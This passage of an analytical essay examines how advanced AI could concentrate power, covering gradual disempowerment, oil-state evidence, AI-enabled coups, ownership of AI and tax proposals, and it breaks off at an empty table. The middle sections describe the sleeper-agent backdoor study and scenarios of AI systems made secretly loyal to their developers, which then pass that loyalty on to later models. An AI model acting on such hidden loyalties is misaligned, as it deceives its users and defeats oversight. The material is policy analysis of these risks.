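In September 2026, Dean Ball applied the theory to AI in the first post on a new OpenAI blog, though he says the views are his own. He argues that states may soon be able to use force without willing soldiers or police officers, collect their revenue from data centres instead of workers, and automate much of the civil service. Such a government would no longer need a broad bargain with society to stay in power. People could then lose their influence even if they kept voting, because a constitution restrains a government only if someone can enforce it.

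Ball wants no single actor or small group to be able to dominate the rest, but he does not conclude that power should be spread as widely as possible. He writes that a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be badly balanced.

Governments might stop needing people's taxes and stop needing human soldiers at different times. In rich countries, income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, and taxes on company profits only about an eighth. Even if companies came to provide the larger share, a government with a human army would still have to worry about whether soldiers would fire on their own neighbours, while one with robot soldiers and human taxpayers would have to worry about strikes. Ordinary people would be in the weakest position if the government needed neither their money nor their obedience, and nobody knows how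 close any country is to that.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument that covers the economy and culture as well as the state. It has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and also because these systems can't function without human work and thought.
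3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one system makes losses in the others more likely.
6. If this goes far enough, humanity will permanently lose the ability to command resources or shape its future.

The first claim is truer of Denmark than of North Korea, but even a harsh government has so far needed to keep enough of its people alive and working. The third claim is the least obvious, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. The fourth claim could hold even if no one's motives changed. For example, a company that makes money by keeping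 people on their phones late at night could use AI to do so more successfully.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people trying to stop all this would have to use one weakened system to repair another. Suppose a parliament considers a law that would make banks keep human loan officers. Banks that have already replaced theirs have higher profits and can spend more on lobbying against the law. Voters ask AI assistants whether the law is a good idea, and may get answers that favour automation. Ministers worry that the banks will move abroad. If the law fails, the banks earn still more, and the loan officers have less money to campaign for the next such law.

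Whether such losses end in disempowerment depends on how much further loss each one causes. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and each loss in the economy or politics causes a loss half as large in the other. Their economic loss would level off at about 13 points and their political loss at about 7. But if each loss caused a slightly larger one, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think the feedback exists but do not measure it, so the step from the fifth claim to the sixth is the weakest part of the argument.

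They also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even become richer but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or affect decisions about their own lives. A retired bus driver whose income doubles while AI companies' income grows a hundredfold is relatively disempowered. She would become absolutely disempowered if those companies bought the land under her home and the power station that heats it, and no politician had a reason to stop them.

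Relative disempowerment is probably much more likely, since it requires only that AI-run production grow faster than people's incomes. It would also be hard to campaign against, because most people's lives would be improving. People might not find out how little power they had until they needed it.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They named it after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with valuable oil or minerals to be badly governed. A government that gets most of its income from oil has less reason to build schools and roads, because that income hardly depends on how educated or productive its people are. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere.

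They think companies would replace their workers from the bottom up, starting with junior staff and eventually reaching executives. At each stage, the remaining employees would be fewer and easier to do without. Governments and companies would then invest less in people, and people would have less bargaining power.

This argument is narrower than the one about gradual disempowerment and easier to test. It requires only that powerful people look after others less when they stop profiting from them, not that culture changes or AI systems gain power of their own. Oil states provide evidence on whether powerful people behave this way.

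### What oil states suggest

The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He offered several explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low and spending high, which weakens demand for representation. They can also afford larger security forces. Their people are slower to move into the kinds of skilled work that help them organise. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he estimated that oil states were 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers.

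Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. A country with weak institutions may look dependent on oil because it has failed to develop other industries, and it may stay autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. They therefore compared countries with their own past, using data going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

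Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data allowing for this change, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since then. Kevin Tsui's 2011 study compared countries by when they discovered oil and how much they found. A discovery of 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, was followed three decades later by a level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below trend.

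On balance, oil money probably helps autocrats stay in power if they control it. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway, the best-known example, had already had universal suffrage for more than half a century when drillers found the huge Ekofisk field in 1969. The government now saves its oil income in a fund, worth roughly $2 trillion by 2025, and normally spends only about 3% of the fund a year. Norway is still one of the world's most democratic countries.

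But Norway's government still depended on its citizens after the country found oil. They pay high taxes and do nearly all the country's work, and many serve in its army. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but only weak evidence about what would happen if the windfall also replaced the workforce.

Oil states also show that rulers may treat people well without giving them power. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar get free health care and secure government jobs. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and jobs. Good treatment without power is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment, and many people might accept it. However, the timing of the Saudi spending suggests the government feared unrest, and a government with reliable robot police would have less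 to fear.

Rulers seem to be safer with security forces that have no ties to the people they police, and robots would have no such ties. In 2011 Bahrain's government put down mass protests with forces that included many foreign recruits, helped by about 1,500 soldiers and police from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In Egypt that year, where the army was made up largely of conscripts, commanders refused to fire on the crowds, and the president lost power within three weeks. The comparison is imperfect because Bahrain was also divided by religion, with a mostly Sunni security force facing mostly Shia protesters.

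AI differs from oil in one way that could help citizens and another that could hurt them. Oil made autocrats rich in countries that had rarely been democratic, while the leading AI companies are mostly in the United States, an old democracy. But AI companies, unlike oil fields, can move abroad and fund election campaigns. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies might no longer depend on its citizens, but it might depend on the companies' owners instead.

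### Whether votes would still count

People keep the right to vote when they stop working. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet they are among the most powerful groups in many democracies because they are numerous and most of them vote. Since 2011 British governments have nearly always raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. If most people became dependent on the state, no party could win an election while neglecting them.

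Pensioners, though, live in countries that still need their children's work, and many of them own their homes. Nobody has yet seen a democracy in which almost all voters are in the position of pensioners and the government could safely ignore them.

Legal rights have also failed people who could not enforce them. The US Constitution has protected Black men's right to vote since 1870, but after federal troops stopped enforcing it in the South, states introduced literacy tests and poll taxes. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The right became almost worthless once nobody with enough force was willing to defend it. Southern landowners still needed Black workers throughout, so falling demand for their work does not explain their loss of power.

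Elections could also continue but matter less. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, described such a future to the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, the candidate who promises voters the most generous benefits wins, and people accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

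*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a slower route to a similar end, in which institutions concentrate on visible crises, hand more decisions to AI because human discussion is slow, and eventually lose the experts who could take those decisions back. Sahoo puts the point of no return 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. These figures come from a simulation, not data on any real government, so they are no guide to actual dates.

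AI could also make voters more powerful. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that citizens could have AI agents check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements. Few voters have the time and expertise to do this today. If AI made these checks quick and easy, politicians would have less to gain from bad arguments. This would help most in countries where voters can already remove their leaders. In a dictatorship, citizens who catch a minister lying can do little about it, and the same technology would make it easier for the police to find out who had been checking.

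### Rule by AI or rule by a few people

Even if most people lose power, it may not pass to AI systems. A company run by AI agents still has shareholders, who would presumably notice if they stopped receiving money. If AI systems honestly report what they are doing, owners can redirect them and politicians can change obviously harmful policies. A candidate who asked why people were going hungry while the country built more data centres would have a strong campaign message. AI systems could take everything only if voters, shareholders and corrupt officials all failed to claim a share of enormous wealth.

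Rule by a few people is easier to imagine than a future in which no person rules, because it requires only that owners and leaders use obedient AI systems for their own benefit, as people have used armies and companies for centuries.

Many shareholders already have little idea what their companies do, and owners who are aware of a problem may still be unable to stop it. A chief executive who slows down to keep humans involved may lose customers to a rival who doesn't, and a country that slows down may fear that its neighbours won't. Climate change is a partial precedent. Governments have known about the danger for decades but have acted too slowly, largely because each gains by leaving others to cut emissions.

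One way to tell the two outcomes apart is to ask whether the owners could change course. If they could tell their AI systems to stop expanding and fund hospitals instead, and still be in charge a year later, they hold the power. If any owner who did this would quickly lose out to competitors, no one in particular holds it, even though the owners still live in luxury. One outcome may also follow the other. A small group that had removed every human check on its AI systems would have nobody to help it if the systems later stopped obeying.

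### Seizing power without followers

Power could also shift in days, through a coup. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation and have often failed to get it. In March 1920, soldiers and nationalist politicians seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. Workers began a general strike, civil servants refused to carry out the new government's orders, and the coup collapsed within about four days.

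On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out of the chamber and that he had not obeyed. The legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. The leaders of an AI project could build systems that seem to serve the public but are secretly loyal to those leaders. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, influence the public and break into computers.

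Open replacement is the simplest of these. If the troops outside the National Assembly had been robots built to obey the president, no commander could have held them back. A strike like the one in Berlin would have less effect if AI systems could run the trains and the ministries. Davidson and colleagues add that the new ruler could later replace even the coup's supporters, and would then depend on nobody. They expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think that rivalry between countries could push them to adopt the weapons sooner.

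Dictators have an extra reason to want such systems. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky points out that a capable general is also well placed to overthrow the ruler, so autocrats have often appointed loyal mediocrities and governed badly as a result. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) describes how AI could ease this problem by monitoring officials more closely or replacing them. For example, it could flag a change in a local official's spending without relying on informants, who have interests of their own.

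Officials can resist such tools, however. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that Zero Trust, a Chinese system that searches government databases for signs of corruption, had helped catch more than 8,700 officials, but that several local governments had since switched it off. A dictator who wants to replace his subordinates with AI systems has to rely on those same subordinates to install them. He also has to trust the systems, and one with unintended goals could act against him as easily as against anyone else.

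Secret loyalty is harder to judge because it must be hidden from the people who test and buy AI systems. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. This is good evidence that a developer could hide a simple instruction in a model. Supporting a coup would be much harder, since the model would have to recognise the right moment on its own and coordinate with others without being detected.

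A conspiracy of this kind would normally also need many engineers to stay silent. Davidson and colleagues think this protection could disappear as AI systems take over AI development. If a chief executive's research staff were mostly AI systems, he could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him without any other human having to know. That generation could then pass the loyalty on to its successors.

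### How likely a small group is to take control

The pseudonymous author nonplus made one of the few attempts to quantify the risk of extreme power concentration in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), which also appeared in Forethought's newsletter. The estimate is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

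Control by a group of 25 would be a huge change from today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country receives more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company receives as much as 1%. Such a group could gain control only if almost all the existing centres of power failed to stop it.

More than half of the estimated risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already faces few checks at home, so the main obstacle is other countries. In the other route, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. The company would contribute the most capable systems, and the head of government would contribute command of the army and police and the power to block investigations.

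Routes led by company executives alone add up to only about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives is that a company would first have to overcome its own country's government, which could notice the growing threat and act against it. An executive who wanted to take over the United States would start with no soldiers and depend on power lines, banks and courts that other people control.

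This reasoning assumes that the government would see the danger in time. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to create secret loyalties. If a government bought its military AI from a single company whose models were secretly loyal to its chief executive, he would already control the government's means of stopping him. If such loyalties would be easy to hide, the figure for company leaders should be well above 8%.

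These numbers all rest on the author's judgement. They combine overall impressions with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses with wide ranges. Past coups are a poor guide to those inputs because they all needed human followers. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the percentages, because it is based on who commands armies today, which is known.

The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so the overall chance of this outcome is lower. Someone who gave superintelligence this century a 90% chance, and solved alignment a 60% chance if it arrives, would put the overall chance at about 12% (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.23). Because the estimate covers only futures in which AI does what its controllers want, it does not overlap with Christiano's estimates of the chance that humans lose control of AI, and the two risks add together.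 The 23% also excludes milder outcomes, such as a country governed in effect by a few hundred large shareholders, where most people would have very little power.

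## Whether ownership of AI concentrates or distributes power

A few people could come to control AI by owning it, without a coup. Whether this happens depends on what there is to own and on whether owning it gives them control.

### What people can own

Suppose a developer sells tax advice from its AI system. The system runs on chips in a data centre that belongs to a cloud company, which could switch it off. The developer holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy of them could run the model or retrain it to behave differently. The developer's shareholders receive the profits. The customers have only access, and the developer can raise the price, change the model or close their accounts.

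Each of these is worth much less without the others. A thief who copied the weights of a leading model would still need expensive chips to run it for many customers, and the chips would earn little if nobody had a model worth running.

Owning shares in an AI company also doesn't necessarily give people control over it. If a nurse's pension fund holds $2,000 of shares in an AI company for her and the shares rise tenfold, she gains $18,000. But the fund's managers cast the votes that come with her shares, and they may not have much influence either. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta, but special shares with ten votes each give him about 60% of the votes. Even a very large fund can be outvoted. In November 2025 Norway's public wealth fund, which owned a little over 1% of Tesla, voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but more than 75% of the votes went in favour.

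People can also control a company while owning little of it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept about 26% of the company but could appoint the whole board. A list of shareholders can help predict who will get rich from AI, but it is a poor guide to who will decide what AI does.

### Why ownership might concentrate

Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a developer with a million has to recover $1,000. The larger developer can charge less, win more customers and spend the extra revenue on its next model.

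Chips and data centres are scarce as well as expensive. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, cites estimates that Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, was 90% in 2023, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Those figures are old, and a large market share does not prove that a company can overcharge. But few rivals could afford to catch up. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026.

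Some companies also own several stages of production, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells office software that uses those models. Such a company can bundle its model with software that customers already have, or let its own products use a new model before rivals' products can. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large, established companies in fields such as cybersecurity and finance.

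Ownership also matters more as a larger share of income goes to owners. Everyone has only one brain to work with, but many people have no capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If wages disappeared and all wealth earned the same return, incomes would become as unequal as wealth is now. They might become even more unequal, because poorer people hold much of their wealth in their homes, and ordinary houses are of little use to an automated economy.

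Growth alone may not help people without capital. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) simulates an economy in which automation raises total consumption by 18%, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less. They lose wages and have almost no investments to make up the loss.

### How a small group could come to own half of everything

Rich people tend to save a larger share of their income than other people and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel attribute the higher returns partly to investments that are closed to small savers. Start-ups often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now.

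Suppose a group owns 10% of all wealth, earns 15% a year on it and reinvests everything, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3% a year. If total wealth starts at 100 units, then after 20 years the group has 10 × 1.15²⁰, or about 164, and everyone else has 90 × 1.03²⁰, or about 163, so the group owns about half.

| Years | Group's share of wealth | Everyone else's wealth, compared with the start |
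|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 times |
| 10 | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 50% | 1.8 times |
| 30 | 75% | 2.4 times |
| 40 | 90% | 3.3 times |

Nobody in this example becomes poorer, so for the rest of the population this is relative disempowerment.

But this example depends on unusually fast economic growth. Total wealth grows by 4.2% in the first year and by about 9% a year once the group owns half, so returns of 15% could last only if AI caused a long boom. The example also assumes that the group spends nothing. If it spent a third of its returns, its wealth would grow by 10% a year and it would own 29% of all wealth after 20 years. Heirs have often spent down family fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen less as families put more wealth into trusts that stop heirs from spending it quickly.

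Entrepreneurs have also kept old fortunes from taking over, because founders often start with little and end up owning much of what they build. If AI systems did the inventing and managing, the owners of those systems would collect the wealth that used to go to founders.

### Why ownership might spread

The market for models is much more competitive than the market for chips. According to the OECD, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the price of using a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers with the best model at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually stays the best at its price for only a few months.

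This is good evidence that no developer has secured a lasting lead, but weaker evidence that power is spreading, because nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China. Falling prices give more people access to AI without giving them ownership of it. A bakery that gets its bookkeeping done for a fifth of the old price is better off, but it has no more say over the model. The total bill may rise even as prices fall, because agents use far more computing for each task than chatbots do.

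Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a model, change it and keep using it even if the developer objects. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind.

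A gap of several months matters more for some uses than for others. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, a model six months behind could complete tasks only about a third as long. That wouldn't matter for a bakery's accounts, which last year's model could do, but it could be decisive in trading shares or breaking into computer networks, where the side with the better model wins. Companies also use stronger models internally than the ones they sell, and open models are further behind these internal models.

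Open weights also depend on developers' willingness to keep publishing them, which may weaken as training becomes more expensive. People who run an open model still have to buy or rent chips. If competition drives the price of models towards zero, much of the profit may go to hardware owners, who have fewer competitors.

Millions of people own a small part of AI companies through pensions and investment funds. This spreads some of the income, but share ownership is so unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, that most people get little of it. Small stakes also carry little power, and a nurse with a $2,000 stake has almost no control over the companies. Competition among eight developers can stop any one of them from dictating prices, but their executives would still be a very small group to direct most of the world's work.

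### Why rival suppliers lose their leverage

An AI system may depend heavily on something humans supply without any particular human having leverage over it. Suppose an AI-run company would pay up to $100 million for a year's electricity, and supplying it costs a power station $10 million. If there is only one power station, its owner can ask for nearly $100 million, or for a say in how the company uses its AI. If there are two, the owners can undercut each other until the price is close to $10 million. The company still needs the electricity just as much, but neither owner has any leverage.

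Mohseni proves a general version of this. If the AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups of humans, each group gets only its disagreement point, however much the AI depends on the input. Leverage comes from controlling a chokepoint, an input that the AI needs and cannot get from anyone else. This result is bad for workers, because billions of people who can do the same job are in the same position as the power stations.

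Suppliers can regain leverage by acting together. Between October 1973 and January 1974, the main oil-exporting countries roughly quadrupled the price of oil by setting it jointly, while Arab producers cut their output. Such groups are hard to hold together because each member gains by selling a little more than it agreed to. Oil exporters have often exceeded their quotas since then.

Computing has some chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has blocked sales of the machines to China since 2019. Control over the machines gives ASML and a few governments a great deal of leverage, which everyone else shares only to the extent that those governments answer to them.

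In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small elite controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares nothing for humans, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent. The rest of the population needs a well-aligned AI much earlier to be better off. Humans could therefore be better off on average even though most are worse off.

Spreading ownership can make AI harder to control. A government that fears powerful companies would prefer ten chip makers to one, so that none of them can dictate terms. But a dangerous AI system could turn to any of the ten, so a government that wants to be able to stop it would rather regulate a single chip maker. A law binding all ten firms could still let the government cut off the system's supply, but each firm would then have a reason to break it.

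### Whether capital would end up with a few families

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, taxes or reckless heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel disagree with his account of the past but think inequality will tend to grow this way in the future.

In the past, accumulating capital partly corrected the inequality it caused. A workshop with ten carpenters and nine hammers gains a lot from one more hammer, but the twentieth hammer is nearly useless until someone hires more carpenters. As owners accumulate hammers, the return on each hammer falls and carpenters' wages rise. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. If robots could swing the hammers, owners could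 keep adding robots and hammers together, and this correction would stop. Nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to those among them who saved the most and invested best.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have grown quickly by combining imported machines with underemployed workers. If machines no longer need workers, a country's income depends on how much capital it starts with. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

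Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the share of income going to capital could rise a great deal without reaching 100%. Capital can grow forever only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want a 3% return, a $100,000 machine must earn $33,000 a year, however many machines already exist. If land or energy runs short and earnings fall below that level, people stop adding machines, and workers keep some share of income.

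Albrecht is right that the extreme outcome requires strong assumptions. But a rise in capital's share of income to 80%, from its historical range of 20% to 40% in rich countries, would be enough to make most people's income depend on what they own. That would leave a quarter of Americans with very little.

He also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on a return of 5% after tax, and the government takes half of all returns. Savers will then pay only for machines that earn at least 10% before tax. Workers would have fewer machines, so they would produce and earn less. If the tax were worldwide, owners couldn't avoid it by moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

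This is a serious objection for as long as most people live on wages. Under full automation there would be few wages left to lose, and the government could pay the tax revenue to people who had lost theirs. The drawback would then be slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. The two sides are largely describing different periods, and a capital tax that made sense after full automation could do real harm if it were introduced decades too early.

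A consumption tax would do less harm in the meantime, because it does not penalise saving. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But it would not stop the ownership of capital from concentrating, because an owner who spent little would pay little tax and keep accumulating capital.

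Taxing capital would also become harder as growth sped up, because investors could shift their wealth abroad faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes. She leaves her existing machines where they are but puts all her new investment in the other country. At an annual return of 5%, she would have twice as much in the other country as in the one that raised taxes after around a decade, while at 100% it would take less than a year. Robot factories that need no local workers could also be built almost anywhere.

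Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks the whole debate assumes away the main problem, which is whether humans would still own the capital, understand their investments and be able to enforce their claims against systems far more capable than they are. Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, also finds it odd to assume that such systems would still obey humans and today's property law.

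Mowshowitz worries that great wealth turns into power, and that people with no leverage might be unable to collect even the very small tax that would be enough to keep everyone in luxury. Inequality in itself does not trouble him much. He would gladly be a thousand times richer while someone else owned a galaxy, as long as he could enjoy his wealth in peace.

### AI systems as owners

AI systems might also become owners themselves. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation", a legal form that comes close to this. Identifiable humans would own the corporation, but AI agents would run it, and it could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its agents would need a digital certificate to act for it. A public register could show, for example, that an agent may commit the corporation to no more than $10,000.

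The purpose is to identify whom to hold responsible when a swarm of agents does harm. The certificate would link each action to the company, and through it to a human owner. The company would also have money to lose if its agents broke the law. Arbel and colleagues expect that companies will waste their money and fail if they give authority to agents with conflicting goals. The companies that survive would pursue consistent goals and guard their resources well.

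That could be good for accountability, but even owners may find it hard to take resources from agents that guard them well. If the agents decided how much to pay out, the human owner might be little more than a figurehead.

Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up with all the capital if the law lets them own it, because they would be the best at investing. They would not need better returns if they spent less than humans. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth, and they and humans both earn 15% a year. Humans spend a third of their returns on food, homes and holidays, so their wealth grows by 10% a year, while the AI systems reinvest everything. The AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 103 years. If human wealth grew by only 3% a year and AI wealth still grew by 15%, it would take about 42 years.

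Growiec and colleagues describe a similar future, in which humans and autonomous AI systems accumulate capital side by side. Even if the AI systems respect human property, the human share of the economy gradually shrinks towards zero. Inequality among humans might fall as this happens, because AI systems would own the largest fortunes. Anyone who judged the transition by that measure could wrongly conclude that it was good for people.

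The objection depends on AI systems keeping what they earn. In the example with equal returns, a law that made AI-run companies pay out a third of their profits would keep them from growing faster than human wealth. Governments could also tax them or limit what they may own. But a country with such rules might lose business to one without them, and the rules would have to withstand pressure from companies that were steadily becoming richer. Giving AI systems property might make them less likely to fight, but this benefit has to be weighed against the risk that they would buy what they might otherwise have taken by force.

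### Spreading income without spreading control

A basic income would give everyone the same regular payment. It would protect people who lost their jobs, but its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. Growiec and colleagues point out that the payment has to rise with income from capital, or it will become trivial as the economy grows. Owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases.

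Taxes on wealth act on ownership more directly. *Simulating a Postautomation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which a wealth tax lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that pays for a basic income hardly changes it. The size of the fall depends on the model's assumptions, but the two taxes differ because a wealth tax can shrink a fortune, while an income tax only slows its growth.

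The tax would have to be large to offset very unequal returns. In the example of the group that starts with 10% of all wealth, a 2% yearly tax on the group's wealth would reduce its share after 20 years from 50% to about 37%, even if everyone else received the money and saved all of it. Keeping the group's share at 10% would take a tax of about 9.4% a year.

A wealth tax also does little for a country whose AI belongs to foreigners. In Wossnig's simulation of such a country, AI companies abroad collect licence fees worth about an eighth of its output, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of its capital. The country can tax only its residents' wealth. It does better by taxing the fees, either through a tax on sales within the country or when the payments cross the border.

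A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models, which process text in small pieces called tokens. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban has suggested a fixed federal charge per token. Critics reply that developers could change how their models divide text, reducing the token count without doing less work, and that prices fall so fast that any fixed charge would soon be wrong. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing a percentage of the customer's bill instead. This avoids much of the problem and lets the country where people use a model collect the tax, wherever the developer is based.

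Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses from a token tax if they use AI to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI agents would pay no token tax, although the government would lose the tax on the accountants' wages. It would also be hard to tax people who ran open-weight models on their own machines. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to raise less and less relative to the economy, because income would shift from AI software to the hardware it runs on.

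Taxes and basic income leave existing owners in charge of the capital. Of the policies that Growiec and colleagues compare, only universal basic capital changes who owns it. Under one version, large companies would transfer some of their shares to a public fund, and every citizen would receive an equal claim on the fund's income. The payments would grow automatically with the capital.

Ownership of AI would stay widely distributed only if citizens could not sell their claims. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly all of its roughly 148 million citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold theirs cheaply, and managers and a few rich businessmen ended up with much of Russian industry.

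Spreading one kind of property more evenly can also make total wealth more unequal. Suppose a farmer owns land worth $100,000 and a programmer owns shares worth the same. If the government divides only the land equally between them, the farmer ends up with $50,000 and the programmer with $150,000. Song shows that this can happen in a whole economy if people who own little of one asset tend to own a lot of another. Spreading AI shares is unlikely to have this effect, because people who own many of them usually have plenty of other wealth too.

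| Proposal | What most people would get | Who would control the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash | Existing owners |
| Token tax | Cash or public services | Existing owners |
| Tax on capital or wealth | Cash or public services | Existing owners, though large fortunes would shrink |
| Tradable permits to build chips and robots | A share of the permit sales | Existing owners, within a limit set by governments |
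| Public wealth fund | Dividends | The fund's managers and the government |
| Shares that citizens hold and vote themselves | Dividends and votes | Citizens, if together they have enough votes |

Trammell and Patel argue that the main reason to spread capital is to spread power. If the aim were only to spread income, the state could own everything and send out equal payments, which might be more efficient. But people would depend entirely on whoever ran the state. Owning voting shares would give them another source of power, as long as no founder held special shares that outvoted them all. Millions of small shareholders would still find it hard to agree on how to vote, and most might leave the decision to an AI adviser.

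A public fund gives people income that politicians can reduce. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that he had that power. Alaskans then elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has usually approved less.

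## Ways to keep human control and what each costs

Spreading AI among more owners gives more people a say over it, but also lets more people run a dangerous system. If only three companies can build the most capable models, one or two governments can supervise them and order a pause if something goes wrong. But the people who run those companies have great power, because nobody else has a system strong enough to resist theirs. If fifty companies can build such models, no one company dominates, but a pause needs a treaty and many inspectors. Each company also faces more pressure to let AI agents make decisions without waiting for a person.

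Suppose each company has a 2% chance per year of losing control of its model. The chance that at least one does in a given year is about 6% with three companies and 64% with fifty. This calculation overstates the danger of having many companies if the other 49 could help contain the escaped system, and understates it if competition makes all of them less careful.

Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States, then the only country that had them, proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and offered to give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. None can dictate to all the others, but any of them could start a nuclear war.

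The main strategies for keeping humans in control of AI protect different kinds of control, and each fails in its own way.

| Strategy | What it protects | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
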